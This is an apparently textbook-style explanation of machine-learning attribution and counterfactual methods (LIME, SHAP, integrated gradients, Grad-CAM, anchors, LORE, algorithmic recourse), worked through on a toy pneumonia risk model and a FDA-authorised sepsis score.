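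Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods, including the better-known LIME and SHAP, work by simulating the removal of features. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing situations that differ in one respect. They describe each method by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behavior of the model to measure, and how to turn the measurements into one number per feature.

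### LIME

LIME removes parts of the input in many combinations and fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro and colleagues first break the case into components that a person would recognise, which may differ from the features the model uses. These components are words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image, where removing a patch means turning it grey. LIME then generates several thousand variants of the case by removing random components, and runs the model on each one.

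Next, it weights the variants by how close they are to the original. The weight of a variant z is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME looks for the linear formula g that makes the weighted error

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

as small as possible while using at most K components. It picks the K components with the lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. The weights are the explanation.

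LIME does not need access to the model's internals. In 2016, it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 variants of the input. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes. The variants are random, so the explanation can change with the sample, a problem that Carrillo and colleagues warn of in such methods generally.

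For the toy patient there are only eight possible variants, including the original, so no sampling is necessary. If all eight count equally, the best linear formula is

g = 0 + 20A + 25B − 4S

so the attribution is 20 for age, 25 for blood pressure and −4 for asthma. If only the patient and the three nearest neighbours count, meaning the patients who differ in one feature, the best formula is

g = −15 + 30A + 35B − 4S

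and the attribution is 30, 35 and −4, the same as with removal. The interaction term causes the difference. Near this patient, blood pressure is always low when age changes, so age carries the full 20 extra points. Over all eight cases, blood pressure is low only half the time, so age carries 10 of them.

Each formula is the best possible for the cases it covers, but both make errors. The equally weighted formula is wrong by 5 percentage points for every kind of patient, and it gives a young asthmatic with normal pressure a risk of −4 per cent. The local formula is exact for six of the eight kinds of patient but gives the reference patient a risk of −15 per cent.

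LIME's weighting normally produces scores in between. Suppose each changed feature multiplies a variant's weight by w. In the toy model, age then gets 10 + 20/(1 + w) points and blood pressure gets 15 + 20/(1 + w). The person who sets σ determines w, and therefore these scores. With w = 1, every variant counts equally and the scores are 20 and 25. With w = ½ they are 23.3 and 28.3, with w = ¼ they are 26 and 31, and as w approaches zero they approach 30 and 35.

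The limit K matters too. With K = 2, LIME would list age and blood pressure but leave out asthma, which has the smallest weight. A short list is easier to read, but this one would omit the one entry that should make a doctor suspicious. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that the chosen components can't explain some behavior at all. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain it, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

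### Shapley values and SHAP

In the 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. To apply it to a prediction, treat the features as the players. Start with the reference patient, switch the features to this patient's values one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each step. Repeat this for every possible order, and average the results. For the toy patient there are six orders:

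| Order of adding | Age | Low blood pressure | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| age, pressure, asthma | 10 | 35 | −4 |
| age, asthma, pressure | 10 | 35 | −4 |
| pressure, age, asthma | 30 | 15 | −4 |
| pressure, asthma, age | 30 | 15 | −4 |
| asthma, age, pressure | 10 | 35 | −4 |
| asthma, pressure, age | 30 | 15 | −4 |
| **Average** | **20** | **25** | **−4** |

Every row sums to 41, so the averages also sum to 41. The 20 interaction points go to whichever of age and blood pressure comes later. Each comes later in half the orders, so each gets 10 of these points on average.

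The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set T of features that leaves out i. The quantity v(T) is the model's output when only the features in T have the patient's values, and |T| is the number of features in T. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. For age in the toy model, the fractions are ⅓ when nothing comes before it, ⅙ when only blood pressure does, ⅙ when only asthma does, and ⅓ when both do. The result is 10/3 + 30/6 + 10/6 + 30/3 = 20.

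*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a widely used method based on this formula. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output over a set of background cases, instead of a single reference patient. The base value plus all the scores equals the prediction.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proves that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must add up to the prediction exactly. A feature absent from the case must score zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's score must not fall.

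People often take the theorem as a reason to prefer SHAP, and it is a good reason for anyone who wants shares that add up. But the theorem holds only once someone has defined "absent", and different definitions produce different Shapley values, each unique for its definition. The theorem also gives the nurse with the faulty reading no reason to prefer 25 to 35.

The calculation is expensive, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each feature. With 22 features there are more than four million. One shortcut is to sample orders at random. Another, which Lundberg and Lee call Kernel SHAP, obtains Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear formula, much as LIME does. A variant with k of the n features switched on gets the weight

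π = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, so the formula has to be exactly right for the reference patient and for the patient in question. In the toy model, the other six variants each get a weight of ⅓, and the fit is 5 + 20A + 25B − 4S. It is exact for the two patients that matter most here, but gives 10 points too many to anyone who is older or has low blood pressure but not both.

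LIME with equal weights gave the same 20, 25 and −4, but only because the toy model has no term for an interaction among all three features. If it had such a term, the Shapley method would give each feature a third of it, while the equally weighted fit would give each a quarter.

Kernel SHAP works on any model the investigator can run, provided there are background cases to draw on. TreeSHAP, a faster version, needs the model's internal structure and works only on decision trees and collections of them. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) says that Kernel SHAP assumes the features are independent of one another, and calls this kind of assumption "serious and limiting".

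### Gradients and heat maps

An X-ray has too many pixels to remove them in every combination. A removal method called occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls, but it requires a separate run of the model for each patch. If the model is a neural network and its internals are available, it is quicker to compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Software already computes gradients to train the network and can find them for every pixel at once.

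A plain gradient can mislead because it describes only the effect of tiny changes to an input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, x, whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it raised the output from 0 to 1. The same problem might arise for a very sick patient whose risk score has levelled off near its maximum.

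Their solution, integrated gradients, is to choose a baseline x′, move in a straight line from it to the case x, and average the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at those two points. In the toy model, let A, B and S take any value between 0 and 1, with the reference patient as the baseline. The gradient for age is 10 + 20B, which rises steadily from 10 to 30 along the line and averages 20. The gradient for blood pressure rises from 15 to 35 and averages 25, and for asthma it is always −4. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same scores as the Shapley values here. The plain gradient at the patient's own values gives 30, 35 and −4, the same as removal.

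A computer approximates the integral with a sum over small steps, usually between 20 and 300. With 20 steps, the toy patient's scores are 20.5, 25.5 and −4, which total 42. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare this total with the true difference, here 41, and to add steps if the gap is too large.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 and 0, and the case is 1 and 3. Along the straight line from the baseline to the case, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output rises only once both numbers have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that a list of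 desirable properties uniquely justified their method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples. It gives four different lists of properties that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

In one of the method's first uses, Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. They used an all-black image as the baseline. The scores were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions. They were positive around the edges of these spots and negative inside, and the researchers took this to mean that the network was responding to the boundaries.

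With a black baseline, a black pixel in the photograph equals its baseline value, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and the pixel scores zero, however much the network depends on it. This could matter for a chest X-ray, where air looks dark and a dark area can be a sign of a collapsed lung.

Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on regions rather than pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers, each of which scans for patterns. The last of these layers produces a set of small grids, called feature maps, each recording where in the image a particular pattern is present. Grad-CAM first finds how much each map M⁽ᵏ⁾ matters for a class c, such as pneumonia, by averaging the gradient of the class score y⁽ᶜ⁾ over the map's Z cells:

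aₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y⁽ᶜ⁾ / ∂M⁽ᵏ⁾ᵢⱼ

It then adds up the maps with these weights and replaces negative results with zero:

Heat map = ReLU( Σ aₖ M⁽ᵏ⁾ )

Suppose two maps have weights 2 and −1. A cell with values 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and shows up brightly. A cell with values 1 and 4 gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which is set to 0, so the cell stays blank.

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is only 14 by 14 cells, and software stretches it over the picture, so the smooth patch of colour on a scan is much less precise than it looks. The map is, however, specific to one class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the class "cat" and the dog for the class "dog", whereas some sharper gradient methods produce nearly the same picture for both. Grad-CAM's maps looked very similar to those from occlusion but took far less computation.

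Grad-CAM doesn't divide the score among the inputs, so its values need not add up to the score. It also discards negative results, so its map leaves out evidence against the class. An equivalent display for the toy patient would show age and blood pressure but leave asthma blank. Separate tests are needed to check whether any of these maps accurately reflects what a network relied on.

### Baseline, neighbourhood and missing values

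The toy patient's Shapley values depend on what the patient is compared with, even when the model and the patient stay the same. If the eight kinds of patient are equally common and the hospital compares this patient with their average, as SHAP normally would, the base value rises from 5 to 20.5 and the scores become 12.5 for age, 15 for blood pressure and −2 for asthma. Asthma's score halves because half of the comparison group already has asthma. If the comparison group came from a clinic that treats only asthmatics, the score would be zero.

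Different people may therefore need different baselines. A doctor who wants to know why a patient scores higher than others on the ward needs those other patients as the baseline, while a patient who wants to know why they scored higher than a healthy person needs a healthy baseline. Readers can't tell which comparison an explanation makes unless it names its baseline.

The size of the neighbourhood also affects the result. Removal and a tightly focused LIME describe what happens near the patient, while Shapley values and integrated gradients cover the whole distance to the baseline. In the toy model, the first two methods give age 30 points and the other two give it 20. A narrow neighbourhood suits someone considering a small change to the case. It is less suited to explaining why an older patient with low blood pressure is so far from the healthy reference, because the slope is steeper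 near the patient than on the way to the reference.

The hardest choice is how to fill in the features that a method removes. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using a conditional average, which takes the missing values from cases that resemble the patient on the features still present. This average is hard to estimate, so they describe a common simplification that draws the missing values from the background cases as if the features were independent. A cruder approximation also treats the model as linear and replaces each missing feature with its average value.

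When features are correlated, these versions can give quite different explanations. In the earlier example, red wristbands are worn by exactly the patients with low blood pressure. If the hospital records wristbands but the model ignores them, independent filling with the average patient as the baseline gives blood pressure a score of 15 and the wristband zero. Conditional filling gives each about 7.1, because knowing about the wristband is as good as knowing the blood pressure.

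Anyone who wants to know what the model used will prefer the zero. But independent filling gets it by running the model on patients who can't exist, such as one with low blood pressure and no wristband. With real hospital records, it might combine one patient's upper blood pressure reading with another's lower reading, leaving the upper below the lower. The training data contains no such patient, so the model's output may be meaningless. Carrillo and colleagues raise the same objection to removing one feature at a time.

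Covert and colleagues argue that conditional filling is the only version consistent with the ordinary rules of probability. This makes it a sound way to measure how much information a feature carries about the prediction. But it also gives credit to a wristband that the model never uses, which is a serious drawback if a doctor wants to check whether the model relied on something absurd.

### What a doctor may conclude from the −4

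All the toy calculations that compare the patient with someone without asthma assign −4 to asthma. They agree because asthma doesn't interact with any other input in the formula. A doctor can therefore conclude that the model would have put this patient's risk at 50 instead of 46 without asthma in the record. This is useful if the diagnosis might be wrong or if, as in the real pneumonia data, the negative sign looks suspicious.

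The same reading would be wrong for age. Its Shapley value is 20, but age adds either 10 or 30 points, depending on blood pressure. In a real black-box model, almost any feature may interact with others, so a doctor who sees a value of −4 usually can't assume that deleting that entry would raise the score by exactly 4.

The −4 for asthma is negative to mirror the effect of aggressive treatment in the real records. It does not mean that asthma protects this patient, and it is not a reason to delay intensive care.

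The size of an attribution is also easy to misread. A four-point reduction lowers the older patient's risk from 50 to 46, less than a tenth, but it lowers the risk of the young patient with normal pressure from 5 to 1, a fall of four fifths. A doctor might reasonably care much more about the reduction in the young patient, even though the attribution is identical.

### A sepsis score and its reasons

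The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, shows doctors this kind of explanation. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage the organs. The program estimates whether an adult with a suspected infection has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. In April 2024 it became the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues report in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*.

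The model is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that uses up to 22 features, including age, vital signs and blood tests. It needs 12 of them and can estimate the other 10 if they are missing. A doctor orders the score as they would a laboratory test, and receives a number from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which includes a sample screen. The patient on it has a score of 92, in the "very high" category, and the screen sorts the measurements into those that raised the risk and those that lowered it:

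| Measurement | Value | Listed as |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 63 per minute | increasing risk |
| Systolic (upper) blood pressure | 77 mm Hg | increasing risk |
| Procalcitonin | 5.47 ng/ml | increasing risk |
| Sodium | 150 mmol/l | increasing risk |
| Temperature | 39.92 °C | increasing risk |
| C-reactive protein | 216.77 mg/l | increasing risk |
| Chloride | 117 mmol/l | increasing risk |
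| Platelets | 423 × 10⁹/l | decreasing risk |
| Creatinine | 0.85 mg/dl | decreasing risk |
| Age | 56 years | decreasing risk |
| White blood cells | 11.5 × 10⁹/l | decreasing risk |

Blood levels of procalcitonin and C-reactive protein rise with infection or inflammation. The screen also shows that albumin, another blood test, was unavailable.

The program sorts the measurements by the sign of their SHAP values. Its base value is the mean risk score in the training data, and adding the SHAP values to it gives the final prediction. Since an exact calculation would be too slow, the program estimates the SHAP values with 100 rounds of random sampling. It uses the same sequence of random numbers every time (a fixed seed), so repeating the calculation for one patient gives the same explanation, though not a more accurate one.

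A doctor would expect most of the list, but not the last row. A white cell count of 11.5 is slightly above the usual range, and a high count is a common sign of infection, yet the screen lists it as lowering the risk. The baseline may be the reason, because all 2,366 patients in the training data had a suspected infection, and a count that is high for a healthy person may be unremarkable among them. Correlated features may also play a part. The model separately uses the number of neutrophils, which are a type of white cell, and the method could assign their shared influence to either feature. Or the count's contribution may be so close to zero that its sign is due to sampling error. Bhargava and colleagues found that, among the patients used to develop the model, white cell count had the smallest average influence of all 22 features, while procalcitonin, breathing rate and systolic pressure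 had the largest.

The doctor can't tell from the two lists which of these is correct. The FDA's summary warns that the relationship between features and the estimate "may be complex", and that an abnormal value may contribute little because other features contribute more. That would explain a small contribution but not a negative one. A doctor shouldn't read the row as evidence that the raised count is reassuring.

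The score itself has done well in tests. At hospitals that had not supplied training data, it reached an AUC of 0.81, and the share of patients who died in hospital rose from zero in the lowest category to 18.2 per cent in the highest. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Prenosis employees, reports an AUC of 0.82 for the unchanged model among 6,027 patients, against 0.72 for SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. These figures measure only the predictions, so they would be the same even if the lists of reasons were wrong.

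In 2026 the display still shows doctors which data weighed most heavily, and SHAP is common in medical research too. *Systemic immune dysregulation and local barrier failure as predictors of septic shock* uses it to explain a random forest's predictions for patients with appendicitis, both overall and for individual patients. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Risk Assessment Tool* applies it to a model that predicts deaths among elderly patients whose blood oxygen falls after surgery. LIME also remains in use, and a systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting Among Surgical Patients*, included both SHAP and LIME in its search terms. Attribution has also spread to language models. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal to explain a model's individual answers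 partly with SHAP, using pieces of the user's text as the features.

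## What would have changed the prediction, and what was enough to produce it?

A feature attribution gives every feature a number, but people usually want less than that from an explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. People expect to hear one or two causes, and they usually want to know why something happened instead of some alternative, which Miller calls the foil. An explanation that answers this kind of question is called contrastive. For example, a doctor who asks why a model advised admitting a patient probably wants to know why it didn't advise sending the patient home.

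According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), some philosophers think every question about causes is contrastive, while others doubt this and think older theories of explanation can handle contrast anyway. Someone designing a hospital program doesn't have to settle this disagreement, as long as the program's users do ask contrastive questions.

Suppose a hospital uses the toy pneumonia model, f = 5 + 10A + 15B + 20AB − 4S, and admits every patient whose risk is 30 per cent or more. The older patient with low blood pressure and asthma has a risk of 46, so the hospital admits them. Changing one feature at a time gives:

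| Change to the patient | Risk, per cent | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46 | admit |
| normal blood pressure | 11 | send home |
| under 65 | 16 | send home |
| no asthma | 50 | admit |

Normal blood pressure or younger age would have reversed the decision, but the absence of asthma would not. Older age and low blood pressure were together enough for admission, because they put the risk at 46 or higher whether or not the patient has asthma.

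### The smallest change that reverses the answer

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining a decision by stating what would have changed it. A counterfactual explanation gives the output the model would have returned if certain features had had different values and all the others had stayed the same. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that it would have granted the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant learns this without seeing the model's internals. Wachter and colleagues also hoped that such explanations would help companies meet their legal duties.

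Many changes would reverse a decision, and most are needlessly large. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for an altered case x′ that is close to the real case x but gets a chosen output y′. They solve

min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the model's output for the altered case is far from the target y′, and d is the distance between the original and altered cases. The number λ sets how much weight the squared term gets relative to d. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike training, this search keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the case, but the same software can do both.

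For a yes-or-no decision h, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write the problem more simply:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

If we measure distance in the toy model by the number of features changed, normal blood pressure and younger age tie for closest, each at a distance of one.

The choice of distance matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues recommend

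d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k normally varies. A change of 10 therefore counts for little in a feature that varies by hundreds. Adding up plain differences, rather than their squares, also tends to produce answers that change only a few features.

The researchers show how the choice of distance affects the search, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The data codes race as 0 for white and 1 for Black. With an ordinary squared distance, the search proposed races of 0.3 and −0.4. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, it proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the recommended distance, it changed only the exam score, except for the two Black students, whose race it also changed to white.

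In a medical example, a neural network used eight features to score women's risk of diabetes, and each explanation described what would have given a particular woman a score of about 0.5. One woman would have had that score if her serum insulin level had been 154.3 two hours into a test. For another, both insulin and blood glucose had to change. These explanations mention only one or two of the eight features.

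*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often confuse counterfactual explanations with contrastive ones. A contrastive explanation explains the difference between two outcomes, such as recommending one treatment rather than another. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would lead to a different outcome. The distinction is less clear when there are only two possible answers, such as whether to admit someone.

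### Which changes are worth reporting?

The nearest altered case may be one that nobody could be in. Researchers therefore also require the case to be plausible, often by requiring x′ to resemble many real cases. They also ask for feasibility, which Karimi and colleagues define as being possible to do. A case can be plausible but not feasible. A version of the toy patient under 65 is plausible, since the hospital sees many younger patients, but this patient can't become younger. Guidotti and colleagues point out that a purely numerical distance doesn't account for this. For a 26-year-old, "25 or under" is numerically closer than "over 30", but only the second can happen.

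Short explanations are easier to follow, but changing only a few features can make a case less plausible, for example by raising a patient's lower blood pressure reading above the upper one. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing related features together, such as income and career, when this makes the result more realistic.

They also recommend giving several counterfactuals, because the closest one may be useless to the person who receives it. Their search starts from several random points, so it can find a varied list of counterfactuals. For the toy patient, the list would include changes to both blood pressure and age.

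Showing people only the changes they can make would sometimes hide the important one. Suppose a clerk typed the wrong year of birth and the toy patient is really 60. The counterfactual about age would show that the error changed the admission decision, but a filter for feasible changes would remove that counterfactual. In the law school example, the same filter would have removed the evidence that the network's scores depended on race. Race may still have affected a score even if a counterfactual doesn't mention it, because each counterfactual describes only some of the features the score depends on.

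### What was enough

A sufficient reason is a set of the patient's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed. A simple procedure starts with all the feature values and goes through them one at a time, removing each if those remaining still guarantee the decision. The values left at the end are a sufficient reason.

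For the toy patient, the sufficient reason for the prediction is older age and low blood pressure. Asthma can be left out because the risk is 46 or 50 whether or not the patient has it. Age can't be left out, because a younger patient with low blood pressure and asthma has a risk of 16. Blood pressure can't be left out either, because the risk could then be 11.

The hospital sends home a younger patient with normal pressure. Each of these features is a sufficient reason for the decision, because no patient under 65 has a risk above 20 and no patient with normal pressure has a risk above 15. Both features would have to change to reverse the decision.

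*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) works through a larger case. A model rejects a university applicant who has a medium grade average and a test score below 1450, and who has failed both the essay and the interview. Failing the essay and the interview is a sufficient reason for the rejection. So is the combination of the test score, the grade average and the failed interview. A better interview would remove both reasons. With the interview unchanged, the applicant would need a better essay as well as a better test score or grade average. Knowing all the sufficient reasons therefore also shows which changes could reverse the decision. However, *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) notes that the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially.

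The procedure needs only one check per feature, but each check has to cover every combination of values for the features left out. According to *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023), finding one sufficient reason is easy if the model is a decision tree. For a neural network, even a single check is NP-complete. The procedure can also return a longer reason than necessary, such as the applicant's three-part reason instead of the two-part one. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that finding the shortest reason for a neural network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is even harder.

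In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network. For each class, the small network outputs a range that contains the original network's score. If some features guarantee the answer in the small network, they provably guarantee it in the original. If they don't, they may still guarantee it in the original, so the program tries again with a slightly larger network.

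A three-input example in their paper shows how score ranges can prove that an explanation is sufficient. The network scores one class 46 and the other 15. When two inputs are fixed and the third can take any value from 0 to 1, the first score stays between 46 and 55 and the second between 15 and 22. The ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs are a sufficient explanation. In larger applications, the guarantee often covers only inputs within a set distance of the original, so it may not hold for a very different patient.

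### Anchors

Someone who can accept a few exceptions can avoid most of this work. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. Their program generates variants of the case that satisfy a rule R, runs the model on them, and estimates the rule's precision:

prec(R) = P[ h(z) = h(x), given that z satisfies R ]

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, set to 0.95. The program chooses, from the anchors it finds, the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of cases a rule applies to.

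The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time. If all eight kinds of toy patient are equally common, the empty rule has a precision of 25 per cent, because the hospital admits two of the eight. "65 or over" and "low blood pressure" each reach 50 per cent, and "asthma" stays at 25. Combining the first two gives 100 per cent, so the search ends there. With a real model, the program can't examine every case, so it samples, taking more samples for the rules that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps several candidates at each step (ten in the published experiments) in case the one that looks best at first leads to a worse rule later.

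The anchor depends on which variants the program generates. If they reflect a ward where 96 per cent of the patients with low blood pressure are 65 or over, "low blood pressure" alone has a precision of 96 per cent and wider coverage than the two-part rule. The program would report that low blood pressure was enough. A doctor who applied that rule to a 40-year-old with low blood pressure would expect the model to advise admission, but it would advise sending the patient home.

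*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) measured how often anchors have such exceptions in boosted trees, models that add up the results of many decision trees. One model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor for that prediction was that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. But a toad in the same data also fits that description, and the model classified it as an amphibian. A reason guaranteed to have no exceptions needed six conditions, including a tail and no legs. On two of the five datasets, more than 99 per cent of the anchors had at least one exception, and on two others more than 80 per cent did.

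These figures make anchors look worse than they are. An anchor fails if there is a single exception among all conceivable combinations of features, even if no real animal or patient has that combination, and Ribeiro and colleagues never claimed more than 95 per cent precision. The toad, however, was a real entry in the data. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) adds a theoretical objection. If the model can be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with less than perfect precision is uninformative, because the tree can behave in any way elsewhere and still reach the required precision. For trees of limited depth, even imperfect anchors carry information. In medicine, the exceptions may well be the unusual patients for whom a doctor most needs the explanation, which is a good reason to prefer a guarantee when one is practical to compute.

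Anchors make it clearer when an explanation applies. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what a model would do with new cases, and to answer only when very confident. On income data, students who had seen one anchor were right every time they answered, compared with 68 per cent of the time for those who had seen one LIME explanation. The anchor group answered for only 43 per cent of the cases, against 89 per cent with LIME, but took less than half as long over each. But after two explanations, students were slightly more accurate with LIME, at 90 per cent against 87 per cent with anchors.

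Anchors are least helpful for borderline cases. When a model gave one man a 57 per cent chance of earning more than $50,000, almost any change reversed the prediction. The anchor needed nine conditions and showed little except that the case was close.

### LORE

LORE is the method that Guidotti and colleagues illustrated with the 22-year-old whose loan application a black box rejected. It gives both a rule and the changes that would reverse the decision. The researchers start with copies of the case and let a genetic algorithm alter them over ten generations. In each generation, the algorithm keeps the fittest copies, swaps features between some of them and changes others at random. Half the copies evolve towards cases that get the same decision as the original, and half towards cases that get a different one. For the second half, the fitness of a copy z is

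[1 if the decision differs] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [1 if z = x]

In the toy model, an altered version of the patient scores 1 if the decision changes, plus the share of features left unchanged. The patient with normal pressure scores 1 + ⅔ = 1.67, while the patient without asthma scores only 0.67 because the hospital still admits them. Changing both features gives 1.33. The algorithm therefore favours cases just across the boundary between admission and discharge, whereas random sampling might produce few of them.

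LORE then fits a small decision tree to about 1,000 of these neighbours. The patient's path through the tree becomes the rule, here "if 65 or over and low blood pressure, admit". To find counterfactuals, LORE checks every path that ends in the opposite decision and keeps those that require the fewest changes. Two paths qualify here, one with normal blood pressure and one with an age under 65.

Both the rule and the counterfactuals describe LORE's tree, which can differ from the black box. The two models agreed on the case being explained 94 per cent of the time in data about criminal defendants and 92.5 per cent of the time in German credit data. In the remaining cases, the rule explained a decision that the black box had not made. A program can detect these cases by running both models on the patient's data, and it should also run the black box on any counterfactual before showing it.

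The toy patient's admission thus has several correct explanations, and anyone who shows only one has chosen which question to answer. Low blood pressure explains the admission because normal pressure would have prevented it, and the patient's age explains it in the same way. The rule that age and pressure together were enough is also correct, as are the Shapley values of 20, 25 and −4. A nurse who doubts the pressure reading needs the explanation based on pressure, while a doctor who wants to know which other patients the model would admit needs the rule.

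### Changing the score without helping the patient

Counterfactuals are dangerous in medicine because they look like advice. "With normal blood pressure, you would have been sent home" is true of the toy model. But suppose an ambulance crew gives the patient fluids, and the pressure is normal on arrival. The model now predicts a risk of 11 and the hospital sends the patient home, although the infection that lowered the pressure may be as severe as before. The model learned how patients with normal pressure usually fare, and most of those patients had not recently been given fluids.

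*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes between changing the prediction (acceptance) and changing the real condition (improvement). In its example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops, lower the predicted risk and get in while still infected. Vaccination might lower both the predicted risk and the chance of infection. A counterfactual explanation does not distinguish between the two actions because it ignores cause and effect.

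Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignored causal links between variables, and defended the choice. One purpose of a counterfactual is to help people find errors in their records, and a typing error in one field doesn't alter the others. Accurate causal models are also hard to build and to explain to the public. This defence works well for someone checking a date of birth, but not for someone choosing a treatment. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that doctors deciding how to move a patient out of a risk group might need counterfactuals from a causal model.

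Karimi and colleagues wanted to give people advice they could act on, which researchers call algorithmic recourse. They point out that changing one feature often changes others. In their example, a bank grants a loan if an applicant's salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. Under an ordinary counterfactual, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30 per cent of what they earn, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the $10,000 rise also adds $3,000 to savings. Ignoring causes can also lead to advice that fails. For example, the lower temperature uphill could cancel the expected benefit of moving a rice field there.

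They propose searching over actions instead of altered cases. A causal model predicts how each action would affect all the features, and the program picks the easiest action after which the predictor gives the desired answer. This would prevent some bad advice, but it wouldn't rule out the cough drops, which do change the symptom and the prediction.

König and colleagues therefore change the goal. They look for the cheapest action a that satisfies

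P(Y = 1 after the action, given do(a) and x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 means that the real outcome is good, do(a) means that the person carries out the action, and γ is the required confidence. In simulations, they compared this with ordinary counterfactuals and with causal recourse. Wherever it was possible to game the predictor, the other two methods improved the real outcome in almost no cases. To job applicants whom a model had judged on programming skill, they recommended adding activity to an online profile, while the new method recommended a degree or more experience. Its advice took more effort, but it continued to work when the researchers trained a new model on the same data, which the other advice usually did not.

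The simulations assumed a correct causal model, which the researchers concede is rarely available. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) develops a probabilistic approach that can account for uncertainty when the causal equations are unknown, but a patient still needs evidence from trials or careful studies that the treatment works.

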